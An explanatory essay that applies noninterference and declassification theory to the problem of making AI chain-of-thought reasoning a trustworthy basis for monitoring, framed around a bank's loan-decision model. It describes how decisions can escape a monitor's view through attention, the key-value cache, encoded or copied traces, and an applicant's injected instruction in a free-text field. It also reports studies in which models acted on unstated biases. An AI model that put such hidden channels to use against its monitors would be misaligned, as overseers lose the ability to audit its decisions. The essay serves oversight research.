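# Information-Flow Guarantees for Monitorable AI Reasoning

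## How a language model reasons in text, and what the guarantee would promise

An information-flow guarantee limits which of a computer system's inputs can influence which of its outputs. Computer security researchers developed these guarantees to keep programs from leaking secrets, and some AI safety researchers now want something similar for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor (a person, or more often another program) can read this text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, and look for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

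This kind of monitoring works only to the extent that the trace affects what the model does next, and nothing in an ordinary model ensures that it does. The guarantee would restrict the model's computation so that the decision can depend only on the trace.

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The model reads an applicant's income, debts, credit history and zip code, writes its reasons, and then approves or refuses the loan. US lending law forbids discrimination by race, and *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes the zip code as a strong proxy for race. An auditor who reads the reasons finds only income and debts, but the zip code could still have affected the decision.

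### One step of generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the text so far, the model looks up a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.1 70B). Each layer revises the numbers at every token position. These numbers are the hidden state (H), which readers never see as text.

Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, a position computes three further lists from its hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values. This lets the position from which the model will write "refuse" use information from the position that holds the postcode, even if they are many pages apart.

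At the top of the stack, the model uses the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, a step called sampling, then appends it to the text and feeds it back in as the next input. The model writes its reasons by repeating this process, then writes "approve" or "refuse" by the same process, with no separate part that makes the decision.

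The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute every earlier position for each new token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole input and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, reading the entire cache at each step and adding one new entry per layer. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the paper's formula gives 2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 attention heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB per token. The token itself, as a monitor sees it, is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand, or about 17 bits.

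That comparison can mislead, because the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person in a room whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. Whatever carries over from one round to the next has to be on the board, where a monitor could read it. But the board also holds the problem itself, just as the tokens that determine each of the model's steps include the whole application. The person can therefore look at the postcode in the last ten seconds, just before writing "refuse".

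The cache adds a less obvious difficulty. Suppose the trace contains the words "the income is modest". The model computed its hidden state at "modest" with the postcode in its context, so the keys and values stored at that position can carry information about the postcode that the word itself does not. The model attends to those keys and values when it makes its decision. The postcode can therefore affect the decision without passing through the text of the trace, either by direct attention to the application or through the stored keys and values.

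### What the decision depends on

Let X denote everything the model receives, T the text of the trace, D the decision and W the trained weights. An ordinary model with weights W draws its decision from a distribution p(D | X, T), which is conditioned on both X and T. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, encountered this dependence while looking for ways to shorten traces. The theory they started from treats the trace as the only channel from prompt to answer, but attention breaks that assumption because the answer attends to both the prompt and the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, represent the same situation as two paths, one from prompt to trace to answer and the other a shortcut from prompt to answer.

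A model may settle on its answer first and write the reasons afterwards. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this in five small models on four kinds of two-choice question. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the eventual answer from the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning began. The probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they replaced the finished reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most a fifth of cases in 18 of the 20 combinations, so it usually did not depend on the written reasoning.

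The result is weaker on tasks where written reasoning helps the model reach the answer. On logical deduction, which gained the most from written reasoning, the probes scored only between 0.69 and 0.88. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On easier questions, the answer could be recovered from the model's internals well before it appeared in the text, and on harder ones much less so. A loan decision is probably closer to the easier questions, since the model takes in a handful of figures and gives a one-word answer.

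### A measurement on loan decisions

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found early evidence that traces leave out real influences. Models followed planted cues in multiple-choice questions and never mentioned them. Later models did somewhat better. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. However, planted answers are an artificial test.

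In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied a situation much closer to the bank's. They used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and had one language model propose attributes that might sway a lender. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ only in the attribute under test. Seven models read the applications, reasoned in text, and approved or rejected each one.

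Arcuschin and colleagues looked at the pairs that "flipped," meaning the two versions received different decisions. Because the models' outputs involved random sampling, even the same application submitted twice might receive different decisions, so a single flipped pair proves little. But if the attribute makes no difference, flips should be about equally common in both directions. The researchers tested whether one direction was more common than the other and corrected for the number of attributes they had tried. They reported an attribute as an "unverbalized bias" if the imbalance was significant and the models cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

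For Claude Sonnet 4, membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. Minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6.0 points, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flipped cases. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor who stated an income of $156,564. The model refused the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, after reasoning that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the loan when the application described him as African American, after reasoning that the same income was strong.

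These effects are small and uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points for religion and from 2.7 to 9.3 for ethnicity, and across all the tasks in the study, only 35 of the 52 reported biases have an interval that excludes zero. Some rewritten applications may also have changed more than the intended attribute, although a quality check discarded 42% of the candidate attributes for similar reasons. The program that judged whether a trace cited an attribute agreed with human readers 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the program more often marked a citation where the humans found none, which would tend to hide biases rather than produce false ones. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other six models. Still, the study gives good evidence that an attribute can affect loan decisions while the stated reasons omit it.

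It does not establish which route the attribute took. In the janitor's case the two traces differ, and each decision fits the reasons that precede it. His ethnicity may have changed which reasons the model wrote, and those reasons may then have produced the decision. The whole influence would then have run through the text, but an auditor who read only one file would still have missed it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated the effects through the two routes separately for planted hints and found that a trace can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. Closing the shortcut would therefore remove some of what Arcuschin and colleagues measured, but quite possibly not all.

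### What the guarantee would promise

The proposal, put informally, is to force the decision to depend on the trace alone, so that whoever reads the trace has seen everything the decision rests on. (The formal version holds the text of the trace fixed and requires that changes to the input leave the distribution of decisions unchanged.) Designers have three main kinds of restriction to work with:

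- An attention mask stops chosen positions from attending to others, so that the tokens of the decision, say, cannot draw directly on the application.
- A typed channel passes only values of a declared form from one stage to the next, such as a yes or no, or a number within a range.
- Restricted memory limits what the deciding stage has available, either by giving a new model call the text of the trace and nothing else, or by labelling stored data and enforcing rules on who may use it.

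Ordinary traces are already useful, which raises the question of whether a guarantee is worth the effort. Guan, Wang and colleagues tested a range of frontier models in *Monitoring Monitorability* and found most of them "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that read only the trace did significantly better than monitors that saw only the models' actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) suspects that researchers overstate the case against traces by studying tasks that need no written reasoning, and he argues that a long enough computation has to pass through the text.

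Much of this good behaviour looks like habit. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) examined eleven models and found that they tended to write out their use of a cue even when they could have worked it out silently. The paper tentatively suggests that training entrenched this tendency, and warns that training against a monitor could remove it. A restriction on information flow would not depend on the model keeping this habit.

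The informal promise contains two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that the trace is the only route from input to decision. This depends on how the system is built, so an engineer could in principle check it without understanding any of the trace. The second is that the content is readable, meaning that a monitor can work out what the text conveys to the model. Guan and colleagues treat readability as depending partly on the monitor, because a monitor that knows no French can't use a French trace, even a perfectly informative one.

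Levy and colleagues give an example in which the sole-route claim is true and the other is false. A program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on the ones before it, and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A second program adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both programs rely entirely on what they have written, but a reader who does not know about the 10 will misread every line of the second record. A language model could in principle do something similar with English sentences, and the sole-route claim would still be true.

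Tests that alter the trace do not settle the sole-route claim either. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 74–88% of deletions on five of six tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so after 0.1% when judging the sentiment of film reviews. A high rate suggests that a model uses its written reasoning, but the model may also use the input directly. A low rate is ambiguous too, because the trace may repeat the same information elsewhere. Kimi-K2.5 changed its answer after only about 1% of deletions on mathematics problems, yet its accuracy on them fell from 96% to 2% when it had to answer without any reasoning.

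For the bank, a working sole-route guarantee would mean that two applicants whose traces match word for word have the same chance of refusal, whatever their postcodes. The auditor would then have the text the decision was based on. But the model could see the postcode when it wrote that text, and may have described the same income as "modest" in one district and "adequate" in another.

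## Noninterference and how it is proved

Before the bank can promise that a zip code affects its decisions only through the trace, it needs an exact definition of "affect". Computer security researchers worked one out in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for government and military computers that held both secret and public files. Most systems of the time controlled only who could open which file. As Denning noted in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), this does not restrict where the contents can go next. For example, a user with clearance may open a secret file and copy it into a public one.

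### Labels

Denning gives every file, variable or other container a label, and a policy states which labels information may flow between. She says information flows from a to b whenever a affects the value of b, even if a is not copied into b. When a program computes a value from several sources, the value's label is the join of the sources' labels, which is the least label that covers all of them.

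One of her examples is a database of medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of categories. A figure computed from a medical record and a financial one has the label {medical, financial}, and it may flow only into containers whose label includes both categories. Government classifications are simpler, with four labels ordered from unclassified to top secret. Much of the later theory uses just two labels, low for public and high for secret, and information may flow from low to high but not back.

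Labels ordered in this way form a lattice, and Denning argued that any consistent policy must have that structure. If a policy allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, a programmer could set b to 0 and get the forbidden copy, so a policy that permits the combination has to permit each part. Similarly, if it permits flows from a to b and from b to c, it has to permit a flow from a to c, because a program could make the copy in two steps. This is a problem for the bank, which wants information to pass from the application to the trace and from the trace to the decision, but never directly from the application to the decision.

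### Comparing two runs

Labels express a policy but don't define what it means for a system to obey it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, 1982) supplied such a definition, called noninterference. Users with high clearance don't interfere with users with low clearance if deleting all the high-clearance users' commands from a run, then running the machine again, changes nothing that the low-clearance users see. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates this as a condition on the set of all runs the machine can produce. For each run in the set, the set must also contain a run with no high inputs and exactly the same low inputs and outputs.

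Research on programs mostly uses a variant that changes secret values instead of deleting secret commands. The version in *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* is typical. Call two states of memory, m₁ and m₂, low-equivalent (m₁ ≈ m₂) if every low variable has the same value in both. Write P(m) for the memory that program P leaves behind when it starts from m. Then P satisfies noninterference if, for every m₁ and m₂,

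m₁ ≈ m₂ implies P(m₁) ≈ P(m₂).

Noninterference requires runs that agree on low inputs to agree on low outputs. The one-line program leak := secret, where leak is low and secret is high, fails this condition. If two runs both start with leak at 0, but secret is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, their starting states are low-equivalent, yet leak ends at 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. The reverse program, secret := leak, passes because it never changes leak.

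### Trust in place of secrecy

The same definition works for integrity, the security term for trustworthiness. If "low" is replaced with "trusted" and "high" with "untrusted", the definition requires that untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted outputs. An airliner's flight controls, for example, should respond the same way whatever passengers type into their seat-back screens, even though nothing they type is secret. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) handles both cases with one set of rules, in which information may flow from trusted to untrusted just as it may flow from low to high.

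The bank's problem is closer to integrity than to secrecy. The auditor already has the whole application, including the zip code, but the application might influence the decision by a route the auditor cannot read.

Applied strictly, though, the integrity version is too restrictive. If the application X is untrusted and the decision D is trusted, then D can't depend on the applicant's income either, and the bank would have to treat every applicant alike. The trace-only property (the same trace always gives the same distribution of decisions) avoids this by treating the trace T as a trusted input to the deciding stage, but the bank still needs a reason to trust text that the model wrote after reading X.

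### Why one run never settles it

Many security rules apply to one run at a time. If a rule forbids a program from writing to the network after reading a file, the log of a single run is enough to show a violation. No single log can show a violation of noninterference. Suppose a log records that an applicant from zip code 12345 was refused. Whether that run violates noninterference depends on what the program would have done with a different zip code, which the log doesn't record.

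Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about single runs a trace property ("trace" here means the record of an execution, not a model's written reasoning). Formally, it is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to that set. They introduced the name hyperproperty for a rule about the whole collection of runs a system can produce, formally a set of sets of runs. Another of their examples is a service contract that promises an average response time under one second across all runs, which no single run can break or fulfil by itself.

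Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes a close relative of the two-run definition as a formula:

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Noninterference requires that, for every pair of runs, if the low inputs match, then the outputs a low user sees match at every step. Software can check this property automatically for a system with finitely many states. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, which makes exhaustive checking infeasible for most real software.

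A single pair of runs can therefore disprove noninterference for a deterministic program, if the runs have the same low inputs and different low outputs. Matching pairs prove it only if they cover every case. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all match, the true rate of mismatches among such pairs could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A program that refuses only applicants from ZIP code 12345 who earn exactly $31,417 would pass almost any random test. The paired loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues used were two-run tests of this kind, with an attribute such as religion as the input that should make no difference. They could reveal a bias, but they could not certify that a model had none, however many were run.

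### Checking the program's text

A proof has to cover every pair of runs, so it is based on the text of the program. Denning proposed that a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, should check the flows before the program runs. Checking during the run can leak information. In her example, a program deliberately commits x violations, where x is secret. The system blocks each one, but anyone who counts the entries in the error log learns x.

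Denning gave only informal arguments that her check was sound. Twenty years later, Volpano and colleagues recast it as a type system and proved that it was. An ordinary type system is a set of rules by which a compiler rejects nonsense such as adding a number to a word. In theirs, the types are security labels:

```
x : τ var     e : τ
-------------------
x := e : τ cmd

e : τ     c₁ : τ cmd     c₂ : τ cmd
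-----------------------------------
if e then c₁ else c₂ : τ cmd
```

In each rule, the statement below the line follows from the statements above it. The type τ is a label, and "x : τ var" means that the variable x has that label. "e : τ" means that the expression e reads only variables at τ or lower. "c : τ cmd" means that the command c assigns only to variables at τ or higher. Other rules let the compiler raise an expression's label or lower a command's label.

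An assignment passes if the expression's label may flow to the variable's label. A conditional passes if both branches pass and the condition's label may flow to the label of every variable assigned in either branch. The compiler checks both branches because a program can reveal information by not taking a branch.

Here is a six-line lending program. The variables income, debts, margin and decision are trusted, while zip and office are untrusted, meaning they may not affect anything trusted.

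```
1  margin := income - debts;
2  if 20000 < margin
3    then decision := 1
4    else decision := 0;
5  if zip = 12345
6    then office := 1 else office := 2
```

The rules accept it. Line 1 computes a trusted value from trusted variables. The condition on line 2 reads only `margin`, so it may control the trusted variable `decision`. The condition on line 5 is untrusted, but it controls only the choice of office that handles the paperwork, and that choice is also untrusted.

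If line 6 becomes "then decision := 0 else office := 2", the program refuses every applicant from 12345, although no line copies zip into decision. The rules reject this program because an untrusted condition controls an assignment to a trusted variable.

The soundness theorem connects these rules to the two-run definition. If a program passes, and two starting memories agree on every variable at or below some label, then the final memories also agree on those variables, provided both runs finish. The proof goes through the program one construct at a time. Suppose two runs of the lending program start with memories that differ only in untrusted variables. An assignment to a trusted variable reads only trusted variables, so both runs assign the same value. If the condition of a conditional is trusted, both runs take the same branch. If it is untrusted, they may take different branches, but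 neither branch can assign to a trusted variable, so the runs still agree on the trusted variables.

The rules also reject some harmless programs. The assignment decision := zip - zip always sets decision to 0, but the rules reject it because the expression reads an untrusted variable. A rejection therefore means only that the rules could not prove the program safe, and a programmer may have to rewrite code that never leaked anything.

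### Runs that never finish and runs that involve chance

The condition that both runs finish leaves a gap. Put this line at the top of the lending program:

```
while zip = 12345 do office := 1;
```

The rules accept the loop because zip and office are both untrusted. But the loop never ends for an applicant from 12345, so that applicant never gets a decision and everyone else does. Researchers call a definition that ignores such differences termination-insensitive. A termination-sensitive definition also requires that if one of two low-equivalent runs finishes, the other does too. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be using up its token allowance on some applications before reaching a decision.

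Random choice causes a different problem. Volpano and colleagues observe that their theorem fails if a program may store a random number in a low variable, because two runs that start from identical memories can then end differently. A language model that samples its output has the same problem.

One response is generalized noninterference, which requires only that the same outputs remain possible. Clarkson and Schneider also express it as a hyperproperty. This requirement would be nearly useless for a language model. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a model gives every token a probability above zero, so "approve" and "refuse" are always both possible. A model that refused 1% of applicants in one district and 99% in another would satisfy this requirement.

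The probabilistic version compares the probabilities themselves. Applied to the trace-only property, it requires that for every trace t, every decision d, and every two inputs x and x′,

p(D = d | X = x, T = t) = p(D = d | X = x′, T = t).

An engineer can sometimes reduce the problem to the simpler, deterministic one by treating the random numbers used in sampling as another trusted input. If the same trace and random numbers always give the same decision, whatever the application contains, then the probabilities must also be equal. However, a system can satisfy the probabilistic version and still fail this stricter check.

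### The seL4 kernel

The lending program is a toy, but noninterference proofs also exist for software that people use. An operating-system kernel is the program with full control over a computer's memory and hardware. seL4 is a small kernel that can divide a machine into partitions, each with its own software, under a policy that states which partitions may send information to which others. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel enforces such a policy. Their computer-checked proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel. They assumed that all the software in the partitions is malicious and cooperates to break the policy, and that the attacker knows the code of the entire system.

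Their definition compares two runs. If two states of the machine agree on a partition p, on the scheduler (which selects the partition to run), and on every partition that the policy allows to influence p over the next n steps, then they must still agree on p after those n steps. The policy can let partition 1 send to partition 2, and partition 2 send to partition 3, without letting partition 1 send directly to partition 3. Denning's lattice does not allow this arrangement, but the bank wants it, with the application as partition 1, the trace as partition 2 and the decision as partition 3.

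Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for a mathematical specification that is shorter than the C code, then carried the result over to the code. They could do this because an earlier project, which took about 25 person-years, had proved that the code does only what the specification permits.

That step can go wrong, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. Suppose a specification leaves open whether a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a program that always outputs the secret bit meets the specification and leaks the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore chose a definition that rules out any open choice whose result a partition could observe. Removing those choices from the specification took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, compared with 26 for the security proof itself.

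The proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. If one partition deleted its reference, the kernel's next step depended on whether another partition still held one, so information could pass between them. The researchers closed this channel by requiring whoever configures the system to keep a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, where no partition can reach it. They dealt with another channel by requiring that all hardware interrupts except the timer stay off.

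Other assumptions concern what lies outside the C code. Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware, 450 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine all work correctly, and that no device reads or writes memory without going through the processor.

Murray and colleagues left timing out because their mathematical model of the machine counts timer ticks but can't represent one operation taking slightly longer than another. On a real machine, partitions share the processor's cache, so one partition's activity can change how fast another runs. A partition can also overrun its turn by calling the kernel just before the turn ends. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully guarantee the absence of such timing channels on modern commodity hardware. Remedies such as clearing the cache at every switch slow the system down, and they leave that trade-off to whoever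 deploys it.

### What the proofs rely on

Both the type system and the seL4 proof depend on code in which every operation has a fixed meaning. A line such as `margin := income - debts` shows which variables it reads and which one it changes, and the person who assigned the labels knew what each variable was for. The software that runs a language model can be read this way, but most of the model's behavior comes from its billions of weights, and no single weight stands for "use the zip code".

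Denning's join still applies to the arithmetic, but the labels it produces are unhelpful. Every position attends to all earlier ones, so from the first layer on, the label of every hidden state after the zip code includes the zip code. A type checker would reject the decision whether or not the zip code makes any practical difference. The ordinary software around the weights, which controls what the deciding stage can read, is a more promising place for a proof.

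The proofs also need a complete list of the channels through which information can travel, and new programming language features can add to that list. Geoffrey Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of an array, which is a numbered row of variables. If the array a starts out full of zeros, the assignment a[secret] := 1 stores only the constant 1, but a program can then learn the secret by searching the array for the position of the 1. A rule that checked only the value on the right-hand side of the assignment would miss this leak.

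A proof can reveal a channel only if its model of the machine includes that channel, as it did for deleted references in seL4. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) and forgetting to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could then leave a message in the registers for the next. If the kernel itself never read them, the proof could still succeed.

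## Declassification and the trace as the only permitted route

Plain noninterference rules out many programs that do what their owners want. Sabelfeld and Myers (2004), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give the examples of a login screen that reveals a little about the password each time it rejects a guess, and a payroll report that publishes an average of secret salaries. The bank's loan decision likewise has to depend on the application, so the bank needs a looser policy that lets the application (X) affect the decision (D) only through the trace (T).

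### Rushby's encryption device

Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) studies policies of this kind. Its main example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. A component called Red receives the unencrypted messages, and another called Black sends them out. Between them, a component called Crypto encrypts the body of each message, and one called Bypass forwards the header unencrypted because the network's switches have to read it. Information may flow from Red to Black only through Crypto or Bypass.

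Goguen and Meseguer's definition can't express this policy. Forbidding Red from interfering with Black is too strong, because everything Black sends originates with Red. Allowing it is too weak, because Red could then send unencrypted messages straight to the network. Rushby calls the policy intransitive because Red may affect Crypto and Crypto may affect Black, but Red may not affect Black directly.

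Haigh and Young found a definition that works for such policies in the 1980s, and Rushby later adopted it. Their test deletes only those of Red's actions that no intermediary had a chance to pass on, whereas the original test deletes all of Red's actions from a run. One of Red's actions stays in the run if Crypto or Bypass acts after it.

In the bank's case, suppose the application arrives, the model writes the trace, and the deciding stage then acts. The test keeps the arrival in the run because the model wrote the trace afterwards and could have passed the information on through it. If the applicant amends the application after the trace is complete, the test deletes the amendment, and the decision must stay the same.

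Rushby also proved that engineers can establish this property by checking individual steps. The check is especially simple for a system that keeps its data in named locations and reliably controls which parts can read and write each one. If one part can write to a location that another can read, the policy must allow a direct flow from the first to the second. The bank's engineers would therefore check that the software handling the application can't write to any memory that the deciding stage reads. They could do this from a list of permissions, without examining the model's weights.

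The policy controls which stage carries information, but not what information it carries. Suppose the trace-writing stage writes a paragraph of reasons and also copies the whole application into memory that the deciding stage reads. This satisfies the policy, because the trace-writing stage carried the information. The key-value cache is a realistic example of this problem, because the model computes the entries for the trace's tokens while attending to the application. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what Crypto and Bypass must do is a separate problem.

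### Four questions about a release

Declassification is a deliberate exception that lets restricted information through, and researchers have proposed many definitions of when it is safe. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sort them by four questions, which also apply to a trace:

| Question | Example with secret data | Equivalent for the bank's trace |
|---|---|---|
| What is released? | Four digits of a credit card number | The facts about an applicant that the trace may convey |
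| Who controls the release? | The owner of the data | The bank, the model or the applicant |
| Where does it happen? | In one designated part of the system | At the point where the text passes to the deciding stage |
| When does it happen? | After the customer has paid | After the trace is complete and the monitor has read it |

Intransitive noninterference addresses the "where" question. A policy that addresses one question can leave a gap in another, as Sabelfeld and Sands show with a credit card example. A shop's policy may limit each purchase record to four digits of the card number without specifying who chooses them. An attacker can then request different digits with each purchase and assemble the whole number.

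When labels record trustworthiness instead of secrecy, as the bank's would, the equivalent of declassification is endorsement, which designers of AI agents also use. Sabelfeld and Sands argue that the same four questions apply to endorsement.

### What the trace may release

Sabelfeld and Myers answer the "what" question with a property called delimited release. The programmer marks certain expressions as "escape hatches", whose values the program may reveal. If two runs start with the same public data and the same values for every escape hatch, their public outputs must also match.

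Suppose the average of two salaries is a payroll program's only "escape hatch", meaning the only secret information it may release. In one run Ann earns $40,000 and Bob earns $60,000, and in another their salaries are swapped. The average is $50,000 both times, so the outputs must match. A program that just publishes the average passes this test. A program that first overwrites Bob's salary with Ann's publishes $40,000 in one run and $60,000 in the other, so it fails, even though it uses the same line of code to publish the figure. Sabelfeld and Myers prevent this attack with a type system that forbids a program from changing a variable before declassifying an expression that uses it.

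For the bank, the escape hatch might be the applicant's margin (income minus debts). Two applicants with the same margin would then have to get the same distribution of traces, whatever their zip codes. This guarantee is much stronger than the sole-route claim, and nobody can verify it from the weights of a model that writes free text. The bank could enforce it by computing the margin with ordinary software and giving the trace-writing model only that number, but the model would then have little to reason about.

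Instructions alone do not reliably limit what models put in a trace. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) describes a test in which models held a secret, such as an unreleased story, and a password that they were told never to reveal. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed the password in its answers to users who lacked it, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google provides to developers.

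Delimited release also has a loophole. Let f be a function that gives a different result for every input, such as encryption with a fixed key, and let h be secret and l public. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this program passes:

```
l := declassify(f(h));
l := h
```

The second line publishes the secret itself. But two runs that agree on f(h) must also agree on h, so the definition never compares two runs with different secrets. The same problem affects an obvious way of defining the trace-only property.

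### Who controls the release

In 2001 Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification, which concerns attackers who can interfere with a system as well as watch it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, adapted the idea to programs. A program is robust if an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. One of their examples is a single line:

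```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can change z controls what it releases, perhaps by copying another secret into z. The type system therefore accepts a declassification only if the released value and every condition leading to that line are trusted.

If the loan form has a free-text box for the purpose of the loan, an applicant could attack the bank in a similar way by using the box to instruct the model to describe all debts as minor. If the model complies, the applicant has chosen part of the trace, and the trace then leads to an approval. The trace is still the only route to the decision, because the attack went through it.

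The application software can label which words are the applicant's and which are the bank's instructions, but *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that the model still reads trusted and untrusted text as one sequence, and that both affect its choice of the next token. Strict robustness would therefore reject any trace that a model wrote after reading the applicant's words.

Myers and colleagues allow for such cases with a weaker property, qualified robustness, under which the programmer endorses particular untrusted values and so accepts their influence on what the program releases. The bank might endorse the stated income, which it can check against payslips, but not the free-text box. To enforce that distinction, it would have to keep the contents of the box away from the model that writes the trace.

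### From conditional independence to an intervention

None of these definitions yet says that the decision may depend on the text of the trace and on nothing else about the application. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, a method for making models rely more on their written reasoning, call a decision process faithful if the input influences the answer only through the reasoning. In the bank's notation, p(d | x, t) = p(d | t). This implies that D and X are conditionally independent given T, so that someone who already knows the trace learns nothing more about the decision from the application. Information theory expresses this as

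I(D; X | T) = 0,

where the left-hand side is the average number of bits that X adds to what T already reveals about D.

This equation is a flawed definition of the trace-only property. I(D; X | T) can never exceed H(X | T), the uncertainty about the application that remains after reading the trace. Suppose the model starts every trace with the application's reference number. The trace then identifies the application, so H(X | T) is zero, and so is I(D; X | T). The equation would hold even if the deciding stage ignored the trace, looked up the zip code and refused everyone from 12345. As with the one-to-one function f, there are no two cases with the same trace and different applications to compare.

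A model that samples its output could in principle write any trace for any application, which closes the loophole in theory, but the measured value can still be close to zero. Suppose half the applicants come from zip code 12345. Their traces start with "This applicant" 99.9% of the time and "The applicant" otherwise, and for everyone else the proportions are reversed. The rest of the text is always the same. The deciding stage ignores the trace and refuses exactly the applicants from 12345. I(D; X | T) is then only about 0.011 bits, although the zip code, which carries one bit here, determines the decision. Only one application in a thousand gets the opening typical of the other group, and only these cases show that the decision follows the zip code rather than the trace.

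The remedy is to create those combinations on purpose. A tester fixes the trace, swaps the application and compares the decisions. The trace-only property requires that for every trace t, every decision d and every two applications x and x′,

p(D = d | do(X = x), do(T = t)) = p(D = d | do(X = x′), do(T = t)).

Here "do" marks a value that the tester sets rather than observes. The equation has the same form as the probabilistic one in the previous section, but it also covers combinations that the system would never produce by itself. In the example above, keeping the words "This applicant" and changing the zip code reverses the decision every time, so the shortcut is obvious. Wang and colleagues evaluate their method with a version of this test, the controlled direct effect. They keep the reasoning fixed, replace the question and see whether the answer changes.

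Suppose an applicant from zip code 12345 has an income of $31,000 and debts of $12,000. The model writes, "Income is modest, and the margin is below $20,000." After that trace, it refuses the loan 90% of the time. When a tester changes the zip code but keeps the trace word for word, the model refuses 60% of the time. The zip code must therefore have caused the 30-point difference through some route other than the trace.

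The tester has to run the model again on the new application followed by the old trace, so that the model recomputes its hidden states. If the tester reused the cache from the first run, any information in it about the old zip code would stay the same on both sides of the comparison, and the test would miss its influence. Wang and colleagues count information held in the hidden states at the trace's tokens as having passed through the reasoning, but the trace-only property excludes it because a monitor can read only the text.

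The property applies to the applicant's income as well as the zip code. If the tester raises the income to $310,000 and leaves the trace unchanged, the model must still refuse 90% of the time. A deciding stage that satisfies the property therefore can't detect a misstated figure in the trace. Any check of the trace against the application has to happen before the decision.

Other software around the model can also break the property. Suppose a separate program reads the application and lets the deciding model choose between "approve" and "refuse" for most applicants, but only between "refuse" and "refer to a manager" for applicants from zip code 12345. The zip code then affects the outcome without appearing in the trace or reaching the deciding model. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) therefore places the choice of possible actions inside the protected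 boundary, along with the selection of premises and the resolution of conflicts. It proves that excluded content cannot affect the protected answer if every step depends only on permitted inputs and the runs being compared use the same random numbers. The paper describes this as "a sufficient architecture, not an automatic property of a language model".

### Traces that pass and explain nothing

A system can satisfy the trace-only property and still be useless to an auditor. The simplest example is a system whose trace copies the entire application. The deciding stage reads only the trace, but the trace contains the zip code and everything else in the application, and the stage can use any of it in any way. The auditor receives only information the bank already had.

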